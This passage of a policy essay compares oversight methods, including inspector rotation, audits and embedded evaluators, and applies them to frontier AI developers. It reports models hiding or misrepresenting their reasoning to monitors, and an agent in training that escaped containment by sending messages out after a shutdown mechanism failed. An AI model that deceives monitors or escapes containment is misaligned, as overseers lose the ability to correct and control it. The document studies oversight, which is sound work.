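The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. An OpenAI researcher who needs to talk to an outside evaluator now knows that three people lost their jobs over information handling, but not exactly what she may share. She will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this harm without revealing anything about the three by publishing examples of what employees may share with assessors, or by letting someone outside management review dismissals of safety staff. An embedded assessor could also hear concerns directly, with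 limits on what it may publish from conversations with staff.

### Concerns that reached the public

Other employees have gone straight to the public. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited him while promising a bill to pause AI development.

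Few internal dissents get that kind of attention, but in the process Anthropic lost an employee who was willing to object, and Coxon lost his access to the work he was worried about. His warning was about the direction of the whole industry, not a particular model or a failed safeguard, so no internal reviewer could have resolved it by running another test. An NRC-style procedure could have obliged Anthropic's leaders to answer him in writing, but giving him what he wanted would have required them to slow down, and perhaps their competitors too. Anthropic did say around that time that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

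In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

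OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them work at the companies, how senior they are or what share of the staff they speak for. Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story, but they would be a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. Their employers already knew about the kinds of technical dangers they described, and leaders at both companies had discussed similar ones in public. But outsiders did learn that people close to the models doubted whether their leaders would act on those dangers. A safety case has no obvious place for that doubt,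 and an employee would find it hard to put on a form addressed to the same leaders.

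## Does rotating reviewers keep their judgment sharp?

An engineer who criticizes her own company may lose her job. An outside inspector has less to fear, but she may still stop raising problems over the years. By her sixth year at the same refinery, she no longer notices the pump that has always rattled. She has also grown fond of the managers, and if she reports a cracked support now, someone may ask why she passed it in her second year. Rotation limits how long she can stay and replaces her with someone who has no friends at the plant and no past approvals to defend.

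### What a newcomer sees and what a veteran knows

People who favor rotation expect it to expose hidden problems, because a successor may find what the previous reviewer concealed. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to report bad news before the handover. Supporters also expect rotation to restore attention, because people stop noticing what they see every day and start to take a familiar manager's word for things they used to check.

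Rotation loses knowledge, because a newcomer doesn't know which gauge reads high or which repair has already failed twice. For its 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, the GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed 21 of the resident inspectors whom the NRC stations at nuclear plants. They generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new site, since American plants do not share a standard design. Some said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noted early began to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems. An inspector who leaves before then may never see the pattern, and her successor has to start over.

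A simple model illustrates the tradeoff between a reviewer's knowledge and her candor. Suppose the chance that she reports a fault is her knowledge (the chance that she would recognize the fault if she looked) times her candor (the chance that she looks and then reports what she finds).

| Year at the site | Knowledge | Candor | Chance of reporting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
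| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

With these made-up numbers, replacing the reviewer after year six raises the chance that a fault gets reported from 36 to 45 percent, but replacing her after year three lowers it from 56 to 45. If her candor had stayed at 0.9, she would report 81 percent of faults in year six, and rotation would only do harm. Rotation could help more by making her expect a successor than by bringing one in. If that expectation raised her candor in year six from 0.4 to 0.7, she would report 63 percent of faults, more than anyone in the table. So the case for rotation depends on how fast candor falls in practice and why, which probably varies a lot from job to job.

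### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence that reviewers hide bad news, and that rotation makes them hide less of it, comes from a commercial bank in Argentina. Each loan officer dealt with a set of borrowers and reported to the bank on how likely they were to repay. A bad report on a borrower she had looked after for two years reflected badly on her. The bank's rules called for officers to change borrowers after three years, so officers could expect a handover.

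*Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) used the bank's internal records to study how reports changed when an officer expected to rotate. The reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about repayment, and the bank relied on them more in its lending decisions. In an earlier version, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) concluded that officers otherwise left out bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. Their explanation is that admitting a problem hurts an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

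An inspector has less to hide than these officers did, because she reports on someone else's work rather than her own. She still has her earlier approvals to defend, though. The mechanism also needs a successor who benefits from finding problems. At the bank, a new officer had every reason to blame her predecessor for a bad loan before she was blamed for it herself.

Rotation can also make people careless. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which management can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower's character. If a loan goes bad soon after a handover and the information about it was soft, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer who made the loan or the one who inherited it, so both may put in less effort. The paper's loan records show that rotation can hurt performance for this reason.

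That is a problem for risk judgment because much of it rests on impressions that are hard to prove. An inspector's sense that a plant's managers have stopped listening to their engineers may be the most important thing she knows. If she leaves and the plant has an accident a year later, she can say she had doubts while her successor says nobody passed them on. An organization could reduce this problem by having the outgoing reviewer write down her unresolved worries and the successor sign for them, which would at least establish who knew what.

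### Reviewers who come back

Brands that buy from overseas factories often have auditors check whether suppliers follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what besides factory conditions affects the number of violations auditors report. According to their 2021 summary, they used nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations if they had been to that supplier before. They also reported fewer if they had less experience or training, if they were all men, or if the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

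Auditors seem to report less as they become familiar with a site, and more as they gain auditing experience. When a term limit moves an auditor to a new factory, she leaves behind only her knowledge of the old one and keeps her general skill. This is a reason to rotate experienced reviewers instead of replacing them with beginners.

An audit may list fewer violations because the auditors were more lenient or because the factory fixed what the team found last time. To tell which, researchers need a later outcome that the auditor doesn't control.

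Defective medical devices lead to recalls, which give researchers an outcome to compare with earlier inspections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants that make the devices, and sometimes it sends the same investigator back. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed these plants for seven years. The data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants (DOTmed, 2017). The study used a Cox proportional hazard model, which compares how quickly recalls occur in groups with different histories.

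An FDA investigator's verdict predicted recalls well on her first visit to a plant but much less well when she returned, Ball explains in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever her verdict. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the risk was 21 percent higher when the same investigator inspected a plant for the second time and 57 percent higher after the third. Ball suspects complacency. The three researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent of them.

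This estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent people back to plants they already knew to be troubled. Repeat visits would then be associated with more recalls even if every investigator stayed alert. But troubled plants wouldn't obviously explain why the same investigator's verdicts became worse predictors, so I wouldn't attribute the whole result to selection.

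*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* also has little data on long tenures. Its appendix lists 3,197 first visits by an investigator to a plant and 1,285 second visits, but only 285 later ones, so the 57 percent figure comes from a small part of the data. A device investigator who has visited a plant once or twice has little special knowledge of it, so less knowledge is lost through rotation there than at a nuclear plant.

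The least favorable evidence for rotation comes from company audits. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the company can keep the same audit firm. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) studied these changes using confidential data from the audit regulator. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

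On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a change, the audit took more hours and the client paid lower fees, but both effects reversed over the new partner's term. The extra hours probably went to learning about the new client. They also found that firms prepare for a change through "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the work before taking over.

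Shadowing could explain part of the result, because a newcomer who learns the client from the outgoing partner may pick up the same blind spots. Because of the five-year limit, the data also can't show how partners would perform in their tenth year. In all of these rotations, the client still chose and paid the audit firm.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's environmental audits show how little a term limit can do when the reviewed organization picks its reviewer. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in this Indian state have had to undergo a yearly audit. When the auditor is private, the plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team may take on at most 15 plants a year, and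 the regulator can decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

These safeguards looked sensible but did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the inspection trial in the same state, found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which at most plants was less than the researchers' estimate of what proper measurements would cost. Auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements and made up the numbers.

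With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half by lot, 233 according to 3ie, an organization that helped to fund the study, and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
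- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed the reports to be.

The other plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations lower than the engineers', and 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as they would if an auditor wanted to please a client without attracting attention.

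Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that neither chose nor paid them. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

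The experiment can't show what rotation does on its own. Random assignment gave many plants an unfamiliar auditor, but it also took away their power to dismiss him for an unwelcome report. He was also guaranteed a fee, and each reading had a one in five chance of being checked. Any of these changes could have made him more honest, and the researchers introduced them together. They have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped separately in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. To isolate rotation, they would have needed a group of plants that got new auditors but still chose and paid them. The three-year limit also applied under the old system, so the trial did not compare rotation with no rotation.

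The study by Duflo and colleagues suggests that someone other than the reviewed organization should choose and pay the reviewer. Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors. A new auditor could have exposed the last one's false readings but had no reason to, because the plant would have hired someone else the next year. The loan officers' successors, by contrast, worked for a bank that wanted the truth. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and pollution is easier to check than most risks because an engineer can measure it again. Still, the same auditors behaved differently under the two systems during the same period, which is hard to explain by their character or skill.

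After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress considered a milder remedy, requiring companies to change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of the idea, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's experience suggests that it might have achieved less than its supporters hoped, since each new firm would still have depended on the client for its fees.

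### Ten years at a nuclear plant

The NRC pays its own inspectors, so the plants they watch can't dismiss them. The agency has still worried since 1978, when it first stationed inspectors at plants, that they would grow too close to the people they see every day. Callan (1997) describes in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* how the agency kept changing its limit on inspectors' terms. The limit started at three years and rose to five in 1981. The agency dropped the fixed limit in 1984 on the advice of Congress's auditor, restored a five-year limit in 1988, and was preparing to try a seven-year limit when Callan wrote. Safford (2025) records in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten in September 2025.

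Staffing and money drove most of the increases. In the early 1980s, an inspector could expect to lose about $7,700 on a move. The seven-year trial began as a budget cut that would save $1.75 million. In 2025 the agency had trouble filling the posts, and Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, blamed the requirement to move at least every seven years.

When inspectors resign, the agency also loses their knowledge altogether. When the NRC began moving regional inspectors to plants, 17 percent of its reactor operations inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5 percent the year before. By 1997, 22 percent of resident inspectors were leaving the program each year. Residents had then been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, and senior residents for 2.13. If everyone had served a full five-year term, the average would have been about two and a half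 years. Many inspectors were evidently leaving soon after they had learned the plant, well before any term limit could apply.

Evidence that long-serving inspectors lose their objectivity is thin. GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC had not found loss of objectivity to be a significant problem, though the agency had limited ways to test for it. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without rotating them and had identified no cases. More recently, NRC's *Benchmarking* compared the agency with five others and found none that worried about objectivity. Most Department of Energy representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers, and the board that oversees safety at defense nuclear sites dropped its term limit in 2022. But agencies won't find dulled judgment if they don't look for it, and these comparisons report agencies' concerns without measuring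 what inspectors miss.

The NRC could now test whether rotation keeps inspectors' judgment sharp, because some inspectors will stay for an eighth, ninth and tenth year. It could compare the faults they report with those that visiting specialists find at the same plants. However, the commissioners asked only for an assessment of how allowing longer stays affects recruitment and retention.

Exceptions can weaken a limit further. In 2024 the NRC allowed senior managers to give an inspector more than one term at the same plant, even consecutively. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found this inconsistent with the agency's guidance on objectivity, which still had a seven-year limit. It investigated because an inspector had served at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the plant's owner, and then become an inspector at the same owner's plant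 next door. It concluded that managers had followed the rules, but the case shows that a reviewer can change sites and still review the same people.

The agency supplements the limit with other measures. Under NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, managers watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and resident inspectors spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. For plants that handle nuclear fuel, NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) combines the ten-year maximum, which is meant to protect candor, with a handover of about three months and a normal minimum of four years, which protects knowledge.

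### Team leaders at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses shorter terms. It supervises each of the euro area's most important banks through a team that includes an ECB coordinator, deputies from national supervisors and experts. The ECB's *How do Joint Supervisory Teams function?* explains that the coordinator serves three to five years and generally comes from a different country than the bank. Other members rotate too. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, the ECB (2017) said that the length of the term depends on how risky and complex the bank is. It described rotation as a way to avoid "supervisory capture", in which supervisors come to see things the way the bank does.

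A three-year term would be wasteful for a lone inspector who needs two years to learn the job. It makes more sense for the coordinator of a team, because the other members can tell a new coordinator what the bank promised last year, as long as they don't all leave at the same time.

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) proposed a similar rule in December 2025. Its draft *Article 12 The JST Coordinator* (2025) requires team leaders to rotate, but lets the authority extend a leader's term to preserve specific knowledge or experience. That exception is sensible for a difficult case, but any competent leader will have specific knowledge by the end of her term, so the authority could end up extending almost everyone's term.

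### Getting a fresh look without losing the veteran

Full rotation is the most expensive way to get a second opinion, and several cheaper methods keep the veteran in place. In 1983 some NRC regional offices were changing an inspector's supervisor every three years, sending supervisors to plants monthly instead of quarterly, and occasionally swapping inspectors between plants for about two weeks. Most of the inspectors whom GAO interviewed liked the swaps. One pointed out that inspectors can better judge whether a plant is clean after seeing how clean other plants are. A swap therefore improves the inspector's standards and gives her plant a temporary newcomer, though two weeks may be too short for the newcomer to find what someone has hidden.

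Adding one new member to a team can raise reporting further. In the invented example, the veteran in year six reports 36 percent of faults and a newcomer reports 45 percent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports a given fault is 1 − (0.64 × 0.55), or about 65 percent, which is higher than the rate for either of them alone or for the reviewer in year three. If the veteran shares everything she knows and the newcomer stays candid, the newcomer alone could report 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of faults. However, a newcomer who depends on the veteran for a good performance rating may learn to overlook the same things, and the pair would then do little better than the veteran alone. Two reviewers also cost more than one, though a site that already has two can get most of the benefit at no extra cost by staggering their terms.

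Rechecking a random sample of reviews creates the same threat of discovery as a successor would, without moving anyone. Suppose a Gujarat auditor falsifies the reports on 4 of his 15 plants, and engineers recheck each plant with 20 percent probability. The chance that they visit at least one of the four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, so a fairly small number of rechecks can make cheating risky. Nobody seems to have compared this method directly with full rotation. It probably works best where a second person can repeat the original measurement, and less well where two honest experts could disagree.

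The choice depends on how long a site takes to learn and on why reviewers stop reporting problems. Where a reviewer visits for only a few days at a time, as with medical devices, rotation loses little site knowledge, and the FDA study gives some reason to try it. Where she needs two years to understand the equipment, staggered terms and random rechecks seem better than moving everyone on a fixed date. The person who does the recheck should visit the site, as the engineers in Gujarat did, because she won't find problems the veteran stopped recording, such as a noisy pump, by rereading his file.

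## Who checks risk decisions at frontier AI developers today?

Most of the people who check risk decisions at frontier AI developers work for the developer itself. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors work for the government, so a nuclear plant can't overrule them, however friendly they become with its staff. Until recently, outsiders often saw an AI model only shortly before its release, after the developer had trained it and used it internally.

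### Inside the five companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, studies the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and executives then decide. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the executives. In a 2024 statement, OpenAI gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members then included Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

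OpenAI's directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission, making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. This is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the company restructure, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. On paper, the duty answers Wishnick's objection that directors on bank risk committees serve shareholders who want more risk. But a director who believes that humanity gains if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could still approve a great deal of risk for the sake of the mission.

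OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages the most serious dangers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, applies parts of that approach to meet the law in California and the European Union. It mainly covers models the company has released, along with some risks from internal use. Safety leaders can propose changes to it, but the legal department decides which updates it needs. This is reasonable for a compliance document, though lawyers may not be the first to notice a new danger.

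Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, so the officer could presumably block a release, not just advise against it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the expertise and rank that many bank risk officers lack, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the research going ahead.

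Google DeepMind's three internal councils can make decisions as well as advise, but its framework does not name their members. Meta's 2025 framework let a leadership team decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. Meta also promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each major danger, such as loss of control over a model. Owning a risk is the first line's job, and xAI seems to have named nobody to challenge the owners.

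None of these bodies is an internal audit function, the third line in the three lines model. OpenAI mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" in its governance framework, but no internal auditors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do, but those auditors don't necessarily examine decisions about dangerous models.

### What OpenAI's two pauses stopped

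OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company also moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

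OpenAI went further in September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, after an agent in training got messages out through the address-lookup service. A mechanism for shutting the agent down had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Such a failure can leave a reviewer's veto with little effect.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will stop expensive work when they are alarmed, but weaker evidence about the company's reviewers, because both pauses followed failures that everyone could see. The Safety Advisory Group would face a harder test if it had an ambiguous doubt about a model that had done nothing wrong and the executives wanted to continue. Nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors more than six weeks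 after the September pause ended.

OpenAI has since automated one of these decisions. 日本時事新聞 reports that if OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work without waiting for anyone. A fixed rule suits this case because the event is easy to define and the response must be fast. Nobody could write such a rule for a model that seems to be deliberately underperforming in tests.

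OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company's monitors now read the model's full record of actions and reasoning. An evaluation before wider internal use could stop a model much earlier than a review before public release. Its value depends on who sets the passing standard and whether they can hold to it when a deadline is near.

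### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They explained all 780 scores and suggested improvements for each.

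Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
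| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still immature. Appointing a risk officer is easier than working out how likely a model is to deceive its developer, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

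The governance score also covers board oversight, transparency and risk culture. But a published policy is poor evidence about culture, as BP's "Just Culture" program at Texas City showed.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, but did not make clear who could make or veto the decision. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some had weakened earlier promises without a clear explanation.

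Vague wording is sometimes justified, because nobody knows enough about future models to write a framework that settles everything in advance, and such a framework would leave no room for risk judgment. But if executives keep the freedom to judge, someone else needs the power to question how they use it. Judging by the scores, most companies had not arranged for that, at least in writing.

The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. A company may do more or less than it promises. The scores record whether a commitment exists, not its quality, and another scorer might have read the same passage differently. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of SaferAI's staff. A developer could raise its score by adding paragraphs, much as a bank could raise its score on the Risk Management Index by promoting a risk officer who has no influence.

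### The case for internal audit

In the same month, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, proposed a way to supply the missing third line. They noted that outsiders already tested particular models and safeguards, but found little evidence that anyone checked the wider organization, including whether a developer followed its own framework.

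Internal auditors should be able to see whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. A *model* audit might check whether a test for dangerous abilities reflects what the model can do. A *systems* audit might check whether the surrounding logs and alarms work during normal operation. A *governance* audit might check whether a warning reaches the board and whether anyone has overridden a safety decision.

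Model audits examine the danger most directly, but they are expensive, they delay releases, and their results quickly go out of date as models and methods of attack change. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer. They are probably the easiest to reduce to paperwork, because an auditor can confirm that a committee met and kept minutes without asking whether its members understood the risk.

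The proposal's other choices concern staff, timing and secrecy:

- A company could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the combination, since employees can handle the most sensitive material and outsiders add independence and credibility.
- Developers were bringing out major models about every 110 days, so an audit once a year would come around after roughly three new models. The paper recommends different schedules for different subjects.
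- Auditors who see code and test results can give better assurance, but each person with access is another way for secrets to leak. A company could give auditors different levels of access or have them work in a secure room.

This describes a design but does not test it. Experience at banks suggests that auditors need a board that acts on their findings, which Commonwealth Bank's auditors did not have.

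Much has changed since December 2025, mostly through outside review and new powers for managers rather than internal audit. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the companies instead of single models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated. It wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could include only the company secrets that each company approved. xAI was not among the four. OpenAI has given several executives a veto over training runs and had also planned an advisory Frontier Risk Council of security specialists, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

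### Four assessors at OpenAI

The biggest change is that outsiders have begun to work inside the companies. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme (secretly work against their developers), makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, which nobody can test by sending questions to the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

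Anthropic was the first to promise embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted outsiders to attack its safeguards and to judge whether its safety cases hold up, whether teams keep to their conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them.

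On November 16 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly undermine OpenAI's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | One training run in the first phase; a test of the monitors planned |
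| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research will examine four claims that a safety case might rely on: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also lists Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, including a joint test of training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo's staff navigate the company, though the studies of returning inspectors give some reason to watch for leniency.

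METR has the most freedom. OpenAI chose the training run and agreed on what METR could access, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and designs the experiments. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of training, along with records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start by reviewing OpenAI's tests rather than its models. It can read transcripts, safety case documents and some unpublished evaluations. It can also run its own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

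Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. Its specialists will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training, which may well make the models safer. But the arrangement gives outsiders little independent judgment of the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work.

### What the assessors may see and publish

Assessors work under different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of such terms. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for the work. It approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

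OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both assessors can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the company's most capable models and the ones the public knows least about. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. This gives a committee that hears mostly from management an independent source of information, and the committee has the power to act on the findings.

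Conversations with staff are the most sensitive part. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

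An engineer who is worried about her managers won't feel much safer if the assessor has to tell the company that she wants to talk. There is still a reasonable case for this rule, since employees misremember things and repeat rumors.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or cuts, it raises the issue first with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee. This is better than an appeal that ends with the people who made the original decision, though the committee is still part of OpenAI.

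OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally makes people wait before moving between a reviewing organization and the one it reviews, so that they don't go easy on a future employer. Such conflicts are a real problem in a small field where the same companies hire from, fund and buy one another. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

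### The pledge and the pilot

Almost nobody outside OpenAI thinks these terms give assessors employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She thinks those conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

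Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The pilot follows Apollo's advice to test specific safety claims, and it covers training and internal use, which pre-release tests mostly miss. Six people working for four months is a serious effort, but a small one for a company that trains and uses many models at once. OpenAI has not promised to stop or change anything if an assessor finds a claim false.

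*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had publicly said by December 4 that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. An inconclusive report could do some harm if readers took "we found no subversion" to mean the assessors had looked everywhere. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment should reduce that risk for anyone who reads more than the headline.

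OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads that work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

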